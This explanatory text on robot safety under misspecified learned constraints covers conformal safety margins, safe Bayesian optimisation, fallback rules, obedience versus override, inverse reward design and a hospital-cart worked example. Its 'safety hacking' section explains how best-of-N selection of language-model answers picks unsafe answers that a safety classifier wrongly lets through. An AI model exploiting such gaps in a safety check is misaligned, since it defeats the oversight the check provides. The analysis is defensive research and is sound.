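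A robot can also break a constraint that it knows perfectly, because it doesn't move as its model predicts. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) measure this error by running planned routes on the real system and recording the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions on each route. They use split conformal prediction to turn these distances into a margin. The planner then enlarges every obstacle and shrinks the goal by that margin.

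A test of this approach used a simulated quadrotor with random gusts and a learned model of its motion, with 100 calibration problems of ten routes each. With the confidence level set to 30%, about 80% of the planned routes reached the goal without a collision. At 90%, all of them did. A planner without the margin succeeded about 55% of the time on the same problems.

Larger margins also made the planner fail to find a route more often, and these figures count only the problems where it found one. The guarantee covers a random planning problem and, as Natraj and colleagues say, not any particular task. So if the planner found routes for only half of the problems, up to 20% of those routes could fail without breaking a 90% guarantee. The method also relies on a correct map of the obstacles, because a margin calibrated on how far the quadrotor strays from its route doesn't account for an obstacle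 missing from the map.

### Adjusting caution after each violation

Safe Bayesian optimisation tunes a machine one setting at a time, and the SafeOpt algorithm needs a correct kernel and norm bound to do this safely. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, remove both requirements by accepting some violations. The user chooses a tolerable violation rate, and the program keeps a running total Δ, which it updates after each trial:

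Δₜ₊₁ = Δₜ + s · (vₜ − a)

Here vₜ is 1 if trial t was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, s is a step size, and a is a violation rate slightly below the target. Δ determines how many standard deviations of safety margin the program uses. The margin is zero when Δ is 0 or less, 1.96 standard deviations when Δ is 0.95, and infinite when Δ reaches 1. With an infinite margin, the program tries only settings that the user already knows to be safe, until Δ falls again. Adjusting the margin this way keeps the violation rate over the whole run within the target for any constraint function, if the user supplies at least one safe setting and the program can tell when a trial was unsafe.

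The method was tested with a kernel whose length scale was three times too long, so the model was built for a much smoother function than the real one.

| Method | Target violation rate | Achieved violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Online conformal | 10% | Within target |
| Online conformal | 20% | Within target |
| Online conformal | 30% | Within target |
| SafeOpt | 0% | Above target, and above 30% for part of a 50-trial run |

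In the 50-trial run with a 30% target, the online method's best setting reached 97.5% of the maximum possible performance, compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt. With noisy measurements, the program counts a trial as unsafe unless the measurement clears the threshold by a margin. This version met its target at every noise level tested, whereas SafeOpt with the wrong kernel did so only when the noise was large. (Large noise makes SafeOpt more cautious.)

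One application is recommending films, where an unsafe choice is a film that the user rates below 4 out of 5. A 10% violation rate is fine there, but it would be unacceptable for a robot that works near people. The method also reacts only after a violation. A hospital cart using it would become more cautious after a violation on a wet floor, then less cautious over later dry trips, so it could be at its least cautious when it reached the next puddle.

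### A new policy meets different data

The obvious use for a calibrated unsafe region is to forbid the robot from entering it. Feldman and colleagues tried this with the simulated quadcopter, using a region calibrated to contain 90% of future crash states, but the collision rate fell only from 52% to 32%.

The 90% refers to crashes under the original policy, the rule the quadcopter used to choose its actions. A new policy that never enters the region can crash only outside it. Many of the new policy's crashes happened at the corners of the pillars, where the region didn't quite cover the obstacle.

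Another version kept the original policy until the planned route entered the region, then steered the quadcopter back towards a recorded safe flight. It crashed in 14% of flights. Until the warning, the quadcopter behaves exactly as it did during calibration, so the warning system stays calibrated, but the steering afterwards has no guarantee.

People can also react to a new policy. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car may wait for a fast one, so a margin calibrated with the slow car may be wrong for the fast one. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this by changing the policy in stages and adding an allowance for each change:

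1. Start with a margin r large enough to be safe.
2. Plan a route with this margin, run it many times, and record how far people stray from their predicted paths.
3. Use conformal prediction to find the distance q that covers, say, 90% of these paths.
4. Choose a new margin of at least q + b · (size of the change in the plan), where b limits how much people's paths can shift when the plan changes.
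5. Plan a new route with the new margin, and repeat.

Step 4 is circular, because the change in the plan depends on the new margin. If the plan changes smoothly with the margin, a single number κ can describe how strongly a change in the margin affects people's paths. When κ is below 1 and q is no larger than r, the smallest margin that is sure to be sufficient is

new r = (q + κ · r) / (1 + κ)

In a simulation with five other drones, the margin r started at 8 metres, q was about 1.31 and κ was 0.6, so the next margin was 3.82 metres. After several rounds it was about 1 metre, and the drones still stayed within the predicted distance at least 90% of the time. No method caused a collision, so the simulation doesn't show which is safer.

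In the simulation with a car and a pedestrian, the pedestrian moved away from the car, but the prediction did not account for this. With the allowance, the margin settled at about 0.78 and covered the pedestrian's path at the target rate of 90%. A margin of 0.54, calibrated once without the car's influence, covered almost none of the paths. Recalibrating after every change without the allowance also gave coverage near zero in the early rounds, although coverage recovered later.

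Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues still need a safe starting margin and a correct value for b. An engineer can judge b, like the slope bound in safe Bayesian optimisation, but it covers only how people react to a change of plan. For a change of place, such as a cart's first trip to the rainy loading bay, the hospital would need new labelled trips.

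## Deciding how to act when no constraint in the family can be trusted

Collecting new labelled trips takes time, and the hospital's carts must keep making deliveries in the meantime. The designer therefore needs a fallback rule, which sets in advance what a system does when its learned constraint can't be trusted.

### Why acting is riskier than predicting

A learned constraint that is right about 99% of actions may be good enough for predicting what careful people will do. It is more dangerous inside a planner, which picks the permitted action with the highest reward. Breaking a safety rule often saves time, so that action may be one the constraint wrongly permits.

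Suppose 1% of the routes that a constraint permits are unsafe, and these are the quickest. A cart that picks a permitted route at random takes an unsafe one 1% of the time. A planner that compares N random permitted routes and takes the quickest will choose an unsafe one whenever at least one of the N is unsafe. This happens with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 63% for 100 routes and over 99% for 500.

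*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses a simple planner of this kind. The planner draws N candidates, discards those that a learned constraint forbids, and returns the remaining candidate with the highest learned reward. The paper calls it safety hacking when the returned candidate satisfies the learned constraint but violates the true one.

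Pick any reward level t. Let a be the probability that a random candidate is permitted, safe and scores above t, and let b be the probability that it is permitted, unsafe and scores above t. Then

P(planner selects a false permission) ≥ (1 − a)ᴺ − (1 − a − b)ᴺ

The right side is the probability that at least one unsafe candidate scores above t and no safe candidate does. The outcome therefore depends on which kind of candidate is more common among the very highest scores. If unsafe candidates dominate there, the probability approaches 1 as N grows, however rare they are overall.

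Considering more candidates is harmful only if the learned reward rates some wrongly permitted ones highly. In one simulation, 39% of candidates were safe and permitted, 1% were unsafe and permitted, and the constraint correctly rejected the rest. The learned reward was much less accurate for the unsafe candidates, so it greatly overrated a few of them. The share of selected candidates that were unsafe rose from 2.3% when one candidate was considered to 99.96% when 8,192 were. When the reward was equally accurate for safe and unsafe candidates, that share fell to zero by 32 candidates, because the safe ones were better.

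Experiments with language models gave mixed results for the same reason. The candidates were 256 answers to each of 714 adversarial prompts. One safety classifier served as the learned constraint and another stood in for the true one. Going from a single answer to the best of 256 raised the rate of false permissions from 9.1% to 13.4% with one reward model but lowered it to 6.8% with another. The learned constraint permitted the same unsafe answers both times, so the difference must come from how the reward models ranked the answers.

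If the constraint rejects every candidate, the planner abstains. Wachi and colleagues don't count this as a failure, and their percentages cover only the cases in which the planner returned something. But abstention becomes rarer as N grows, so a planner that keeps searching until something passes loses the protection that abstaining would have provided. With another safety classifier, abstention fell from 14% of cases to 1%, while the rate of false permissions among returned answers rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. Over all prompts, the rate of false permissions rose from roughly 10% to 15%.

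Wachi and colleagues also prove that a planner can limit how much its search multiplies false permissions by staying close to a random choice among the permitted candidates. This can't remove the candidates that the constraint already wrongly permits. In practice, it also isn't always safer than taking the highest-scoring candidate. With the second reward model, it selected false permissions 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the highest score.

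### Six fallback rules

| Rule | Trigger | Action | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the input | No hypothesis explains a correction | Keep the earlier constraint | People have to repeat themselves | The earlier constraint was the problem |
| Weight the update | Every correction | Learn less from those that fit badly | Slower learning from clumsy people | A related feature explains the correction well |
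| Stop and ask | No hypothesis explains a correction | Wait for a person's answer | Delays and interruptions | The stopping place is dangerous, or nobody answers |
| Keep to demonstrated behaviour | The situation differs from the demonstrations | Do only what people did in similar conditions | Little progress in new places | The system can't detect the difference |
| Use a backup controller | A monitor finds a component unreliable | Follow a prepared plan to a safe state | More cautious normal operation | The backup's sensors or its "safe" state are wrong |
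| Defer to a human | The model can't explain a person's orders | Follow orders literally | The system repeats human mistakes | The person is wrong, absent or slow |

### Ignoring a correction, or learning less from it

The threshold test for situational confidence, β, can trigger several of these rules. Bobu and colleagues write it as

for every θ in the family, argmax over β of b(β | θ) < ε

where b is the robot's belief after the input and ε is the threshold. They suggest different actions for different settings. A robot that shares a task with a person might stop and ask what the person meant. A robot doing its own task near someone might discard the input and carry on.

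Discarding an input that the learner can't explain can be a serious mistake. In the bridge example, β collapses when the lion moves and the expert takes the lower bridge. If the learner discards this crossing, it loses its only evidence that anything has changed. It goes back to being almost certain that only the lower bridge is off limits, and it walks into the lion on the upper one.

A less drastic option is to learn from every correction, but in proportion to how well it fits. For a robot whose objective is a list of feature weights θ, the update is

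θ_new = θ_old − α · w · (Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)

w = p₁L₁ / (p₁L₁ + p₀L₀)

Φ_planned and Φ_corrected are the feature totals of the robot's path before and after the person pushes it, and α is a step size. The robot estimates the probability p₁ that its features can explain the push, and p₀ is 1 − p₁. L₁ and L₀ are the likelihoods of the corrected feature totals in the two cases. Most earlier methods in effect set w to 1 for every push. (L₁ depends on θ_new, so the program solves the equation numerically.)

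Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, give an example in which this helps. A woman pushes a robot arm away from her body, which also moves it closer to the table. The robot has no feature for distance to people, so an ordinary learner concludes that she wants the arm near the table. But she could have achieved that with less effort by pushing straight down. The extra effort gives a low β, and therefore a low p₁. Suppose the push reduces the total distance to the table by 2 and α is 0.1. The ordinary update adds 0.2 to the weight on that distance, while an update with w = 0.1 adds only 0.02.

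The researchers first tested whether β differs between pushes that the robot's features can explain and pushes that they can't. Twelve people each corrected a moving robot arm carrying a cup, changing its distance from the table, its distance from themselves or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn during this stage. The researchers calculated β afterwards, giving the robot different sets of features so that the same push was sometimes explainable and sometimes not. β was significantly higher for explainable pushes (F(1,521) = 9.9, p = 0.0017), but the effect was small: the F value implies that explainability accounted for only about 2% of the variation in β. Many explainable pushes were probably too clumsy to have a much higher β than the others.

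Another twelve people then took part in a user study. Each used both the ordinary update and the weighted one, without knowing how either worked. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in two others it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in only one of the two tasks. Participants saw the faulty path and the desired one, practised once, and did two recorded rounds.

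When the feature was missing, the weighted update brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to the desired path (p = 0.001) and made its weights fluctuate less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly between the methods. Across all four tasks, the choice of method accounted for about 4% of the variation in the behaviour's distance from the desired path and about 29% of the variation in how much the weights fluctuated. The main benefit was therefore steadier learning, with a modest improvement in behaviour.

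Participants also reported significantly less unintended learning with the weighted update on a seven-point survey (p = 0.0046), but no significant difference in whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. These results make sense because the weighted update only limits the damage from a push the robot can't explain. It doesn't help the robot work out what the person wanted, so someone who wants a cup held upright may have to correct the next delivery as well.

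For a safety constraint, it helps to separate obeying a correction from learning from it. If a nurse pulls a cart back from a puddle, the cart can stop at once, even if its model can't explain the correction, and decide later whether to change its constraint. A push to go faster deserves more suspicion. Treating the two differently is reasonable as long as too much caution only causes delay.

### Going back to obedience

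*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) studies when a robot should follow an order it disagrees with. In the paper's model, a person orders one action at each step, and the robot can obey or take a different action. The person knows the true reward but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot estimates the reward from all the orders so far and takes the action that looks best under that estimate.

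If the robot's model is correct, the best policy of this kind never does worse on average than blind obedience, and it does better when the person makes mistakes. But in simulations, a robot whose model was missing features disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes earned less than it would have by following every order. A robot with superfluous features obeyed more than one with exactly the right features, and it still did better than blind obedience. Milli and colleagues conclude that having too many features is much better than having too few.

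They also propose a rule for detecting missing features and going back to obedience:

1. Obey the first B orders.
2. For each of these orders, find the reward weights that make that order alone most likely, and check whether a robot with those weights would have followed it.
3. If the share of orders that pass is below 1 − ε, keep obeying from then on. Otherwise, start acting on the estimated reward.

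The rule works because a maximum-likelihood robot follows any single order that at least one set of weights could justify. Scaling up those weights pushes the order's predicted probability towards 1, so the order is always optimal under the best-fitting weights. If an order fails the check, then no weights could justify it. For example, suppose a cart can travel at 0.5, 1 or 2 m/s, and its reward is a weight multiplied by its speed. A positive weight makes 2 m/s best and a negative weight makes 0.5 m/s best. No weight makes 1 m/s the single best choice, so an order to drive at 1 m/s shows that the robot's model is missing something.

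With the first ten orders as the trial period, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. The check wouldn't mean much for a robot that averages over a posterior, because its prior can make it reject even a sensible first order.

These results come from simulated people choosing among random options, and they concern rewards, so they support the rule but don't show how well it would work for constraints. Milli and colleagues also didn't simulate a robot that has many irrelevant features and still lacks the one that matters. This situation is probably common, and the check could easily miss it, because extra features let the robot explain almost any single order. Deferring to people also assumes that the person giving orders knows better. Milli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car shouldn't let a child switch it to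 manual by accident. Likewise, a dispatcher in another building who sends a cart down a corridor can't see the puddle there.

### Lava that the designer never considered

All the rules so far take effect only after a person does something the model can't explain. If all the hospital's trips so far were on dry floors, nothing unexplained would happen before the first trip on a wet floor. A system can instead become cautious wherever its evidence doesn't determine what is safe, even if its model fits that evidence perfectly.

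*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea with a simulated robot that crosses a grid to reach a target. Its designer writes a reward that favours short routes and prefers dirt to grass. The training map contains only dirt, grass and the target, so the designer doesn't think about lava. The test map is 5% lava, and a robot that optimises the written reward literally may drive through it.

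Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

where V is the true value, on the training map, of the behaviour that the written reward produces, and β here describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. Since there was no lava in training, every possible weight on lava leads to the same behaviour there. The evidence can't separate these weights, so the posterior contains some that make lava terrible and some that make it attractive.

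The robot then samples weights from the posterior and picks the path with the best worst case:

best path = argmax over paths of [min over sampled weights θ of θ · Φ(path)]

Lava will usually have a very low reward in at least one sample, so the robot goes around it. Averaging the samples would not have this effect, because an average reward doesn't reflect how much the samples differ.

The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a feature for lava. In a harder version, it had no such feature, only 50 raw sensor readings whose values depended on the terrain. It still avoided lava, because lava produced unfamiliar readings and the posterior was uncertain about how to value them. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could label lava as "target", and the robot then couldn't tell the two apart. Similarly, a cart's camera images might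 contain reflections from a wet floor, but a cautious planner can't use them if the system has already reduced each image to "corridor, clear".

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method needs a family containing at least a good approximation of the true reward. If the robot described terrain by its colour values alone, probably no reward in their linear family would be close to the true one. The method also avoids good surprises along with bad ones, so the robot would steer clear of an unexpected pot of gold. They expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be important.

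Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, which serves as the robot's fallback. Rewards have no natural zero, so the robot has to compare each path with something. A cart whose reference is standing still moves only when moving is better under every sampled reward, while a cart whose reference is driving on as usual stops only when stopping is better under every sample. The same posterior can therefore make a cart stop whenever it is uncertain or drive on despite most uncertainty, depending on the reference. In the lava experiments, the best reference was the robot's typical behaviour in training, probably because the test maps usually still allowed a route much like the training ones. This reference would be a poor choice where the familiar route is dangerous.

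### Stopping safely

Stopping as a fallback can be dangerous if the system stops in the wrong place. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) use the example of a delivery drone that lands when its camera system becomes unreliable. If it descends from wherever it is, it may come down in a tree or on a road. Sinha et al. criticise earlier work for assuming that some fallback, such as handing control to a human, is always safe.

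Their solution begins with a recovery set, which is a set of safe states that the robot can remain in without its camera system. Formally, a set R is a recovery set if a simple recovery policy π keeps the robot inside it whatever the disturbance:

f(x, π(y), w) ∈ R for every state x in R and every possible disturbance w

Here f gives the next state, and y is whatever the robot can still measure in state x without the camera system. For the drone, R could be the set of states in which it sits motionless in a field.

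During normal operation, the planner accepts a move only if the robot could still reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps. The drone might therefore take a slightly longer route that stays within reach of open fields. A monitor with a conformal threshold triggers the switch to the backup. The robot loses some efficiency on every trip, even when nothing goes wrong.

This approach protects against a failing sensor when the designer already knows what is safe. Sinha and colleagues assume that the constraints are correct, that the disturbances have known limits and that the remaining measurements stay accurate. A robot with a misspecified constraint may also be wrong about which states belong in the recovery set. For example, a cart might treat any motionless state as safe and park in front of a fire door. The designer can reduce this risk by choosing a few stopping places with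 the help of people who know the building, instead of deriving them from the learned constraint.

### A choice for the hospital carts

Suppose the hospital's predictive check has failed, and someone has traced the slow trips to wet floors. Wetness sensors will arrive in a month, and until then the carts need a rule for when to respond and what to do.

The cleaners' schedule can be the trigger. Situational confidence can't, because it doesn't respond to wet floors in this example. The predictive check can't either, because it can show from a batch of trips that the family is wrong, but not whether the corridor ahead is wet now. Suppose the schedule flags 95% of the trips that would cross a wet floor and 10% of dry trips. The wet floors it misses are due to spills, and the false alarms occur because some floors dry early.

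For the action, the cart could slow to 1 m/s. This was the top speed in the 20 recorded wet trips, so the cart would be keeping to demonstrated behaviour. Or it could wait at the corridor entrance for half an hour until the floor is dry. If a typical corridor is 100 metres long and a fifth of trips meet a wet floor, the choices compare as follows:

| Rule | Average delay per trip | Trips that break the wet-floor limit |
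|---|---|---|
| Always drive at 2 m/s | None | 20% |
| Wait half an hour when flagged | About 8 minutes | 1% |
| Slow to 1 m/s when flagged | 13.5 seconds | 1% |
| Always drive at 1 m/s | 50 seconds | 0% |

The schedule flags 27% of all trips (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1), and slowing down adds 50 seconds to each flagged trip, or an average of 13.5 seconds across all trips. Waiting adds far more time and is no safer. All the remaining violations happen on trips that the schedule doesn't flag, so a stronger response to the flag can't prevent them.

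The 1% could also be too low if the planner can choose its route. Suppose there are two equally short corridors, each wet and flagged independently of the other. A planner that minimizes travel time takes an unflagged corridor whenever it can, so it avoids most of the wet floors that the schedule flags but not those that the schedule misses. Violations rise to about 1.3% of trips. The increase is small because the planner's time estimate is the same for unflagged corridors whether they are wet or dry.

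With a single corridor, driving at 1 m/s everywhere adds another 36.5 seconds to each trip and prevents a violation on one trip in a hundred. That is about an hour of cart time for each violation avoided. A cart that skids could hit a patient, so the hospital should probably accept the delay for a month. If the carts carried laundry through an empty basement, slowing only when flagged might be enough.

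Driving at 1 m/s everywhere still assumes that this speed is safe on every wet floor, and the 20 recorded trips may not have included a soapy ramp. Staff should therefore have a stop button that always works, even if no constraint in the model explains why someone pressed it. After a stop, the cart should wait for a person to move it to one of the agreed parking places, and the hospital should record the location and the state of the floor. If the data had included no wet trips, the carts would have no demonstrated speed to use on wet floors. A porter would then have to push them through wet corridors, and the carts could record each trip as a new demonstration.
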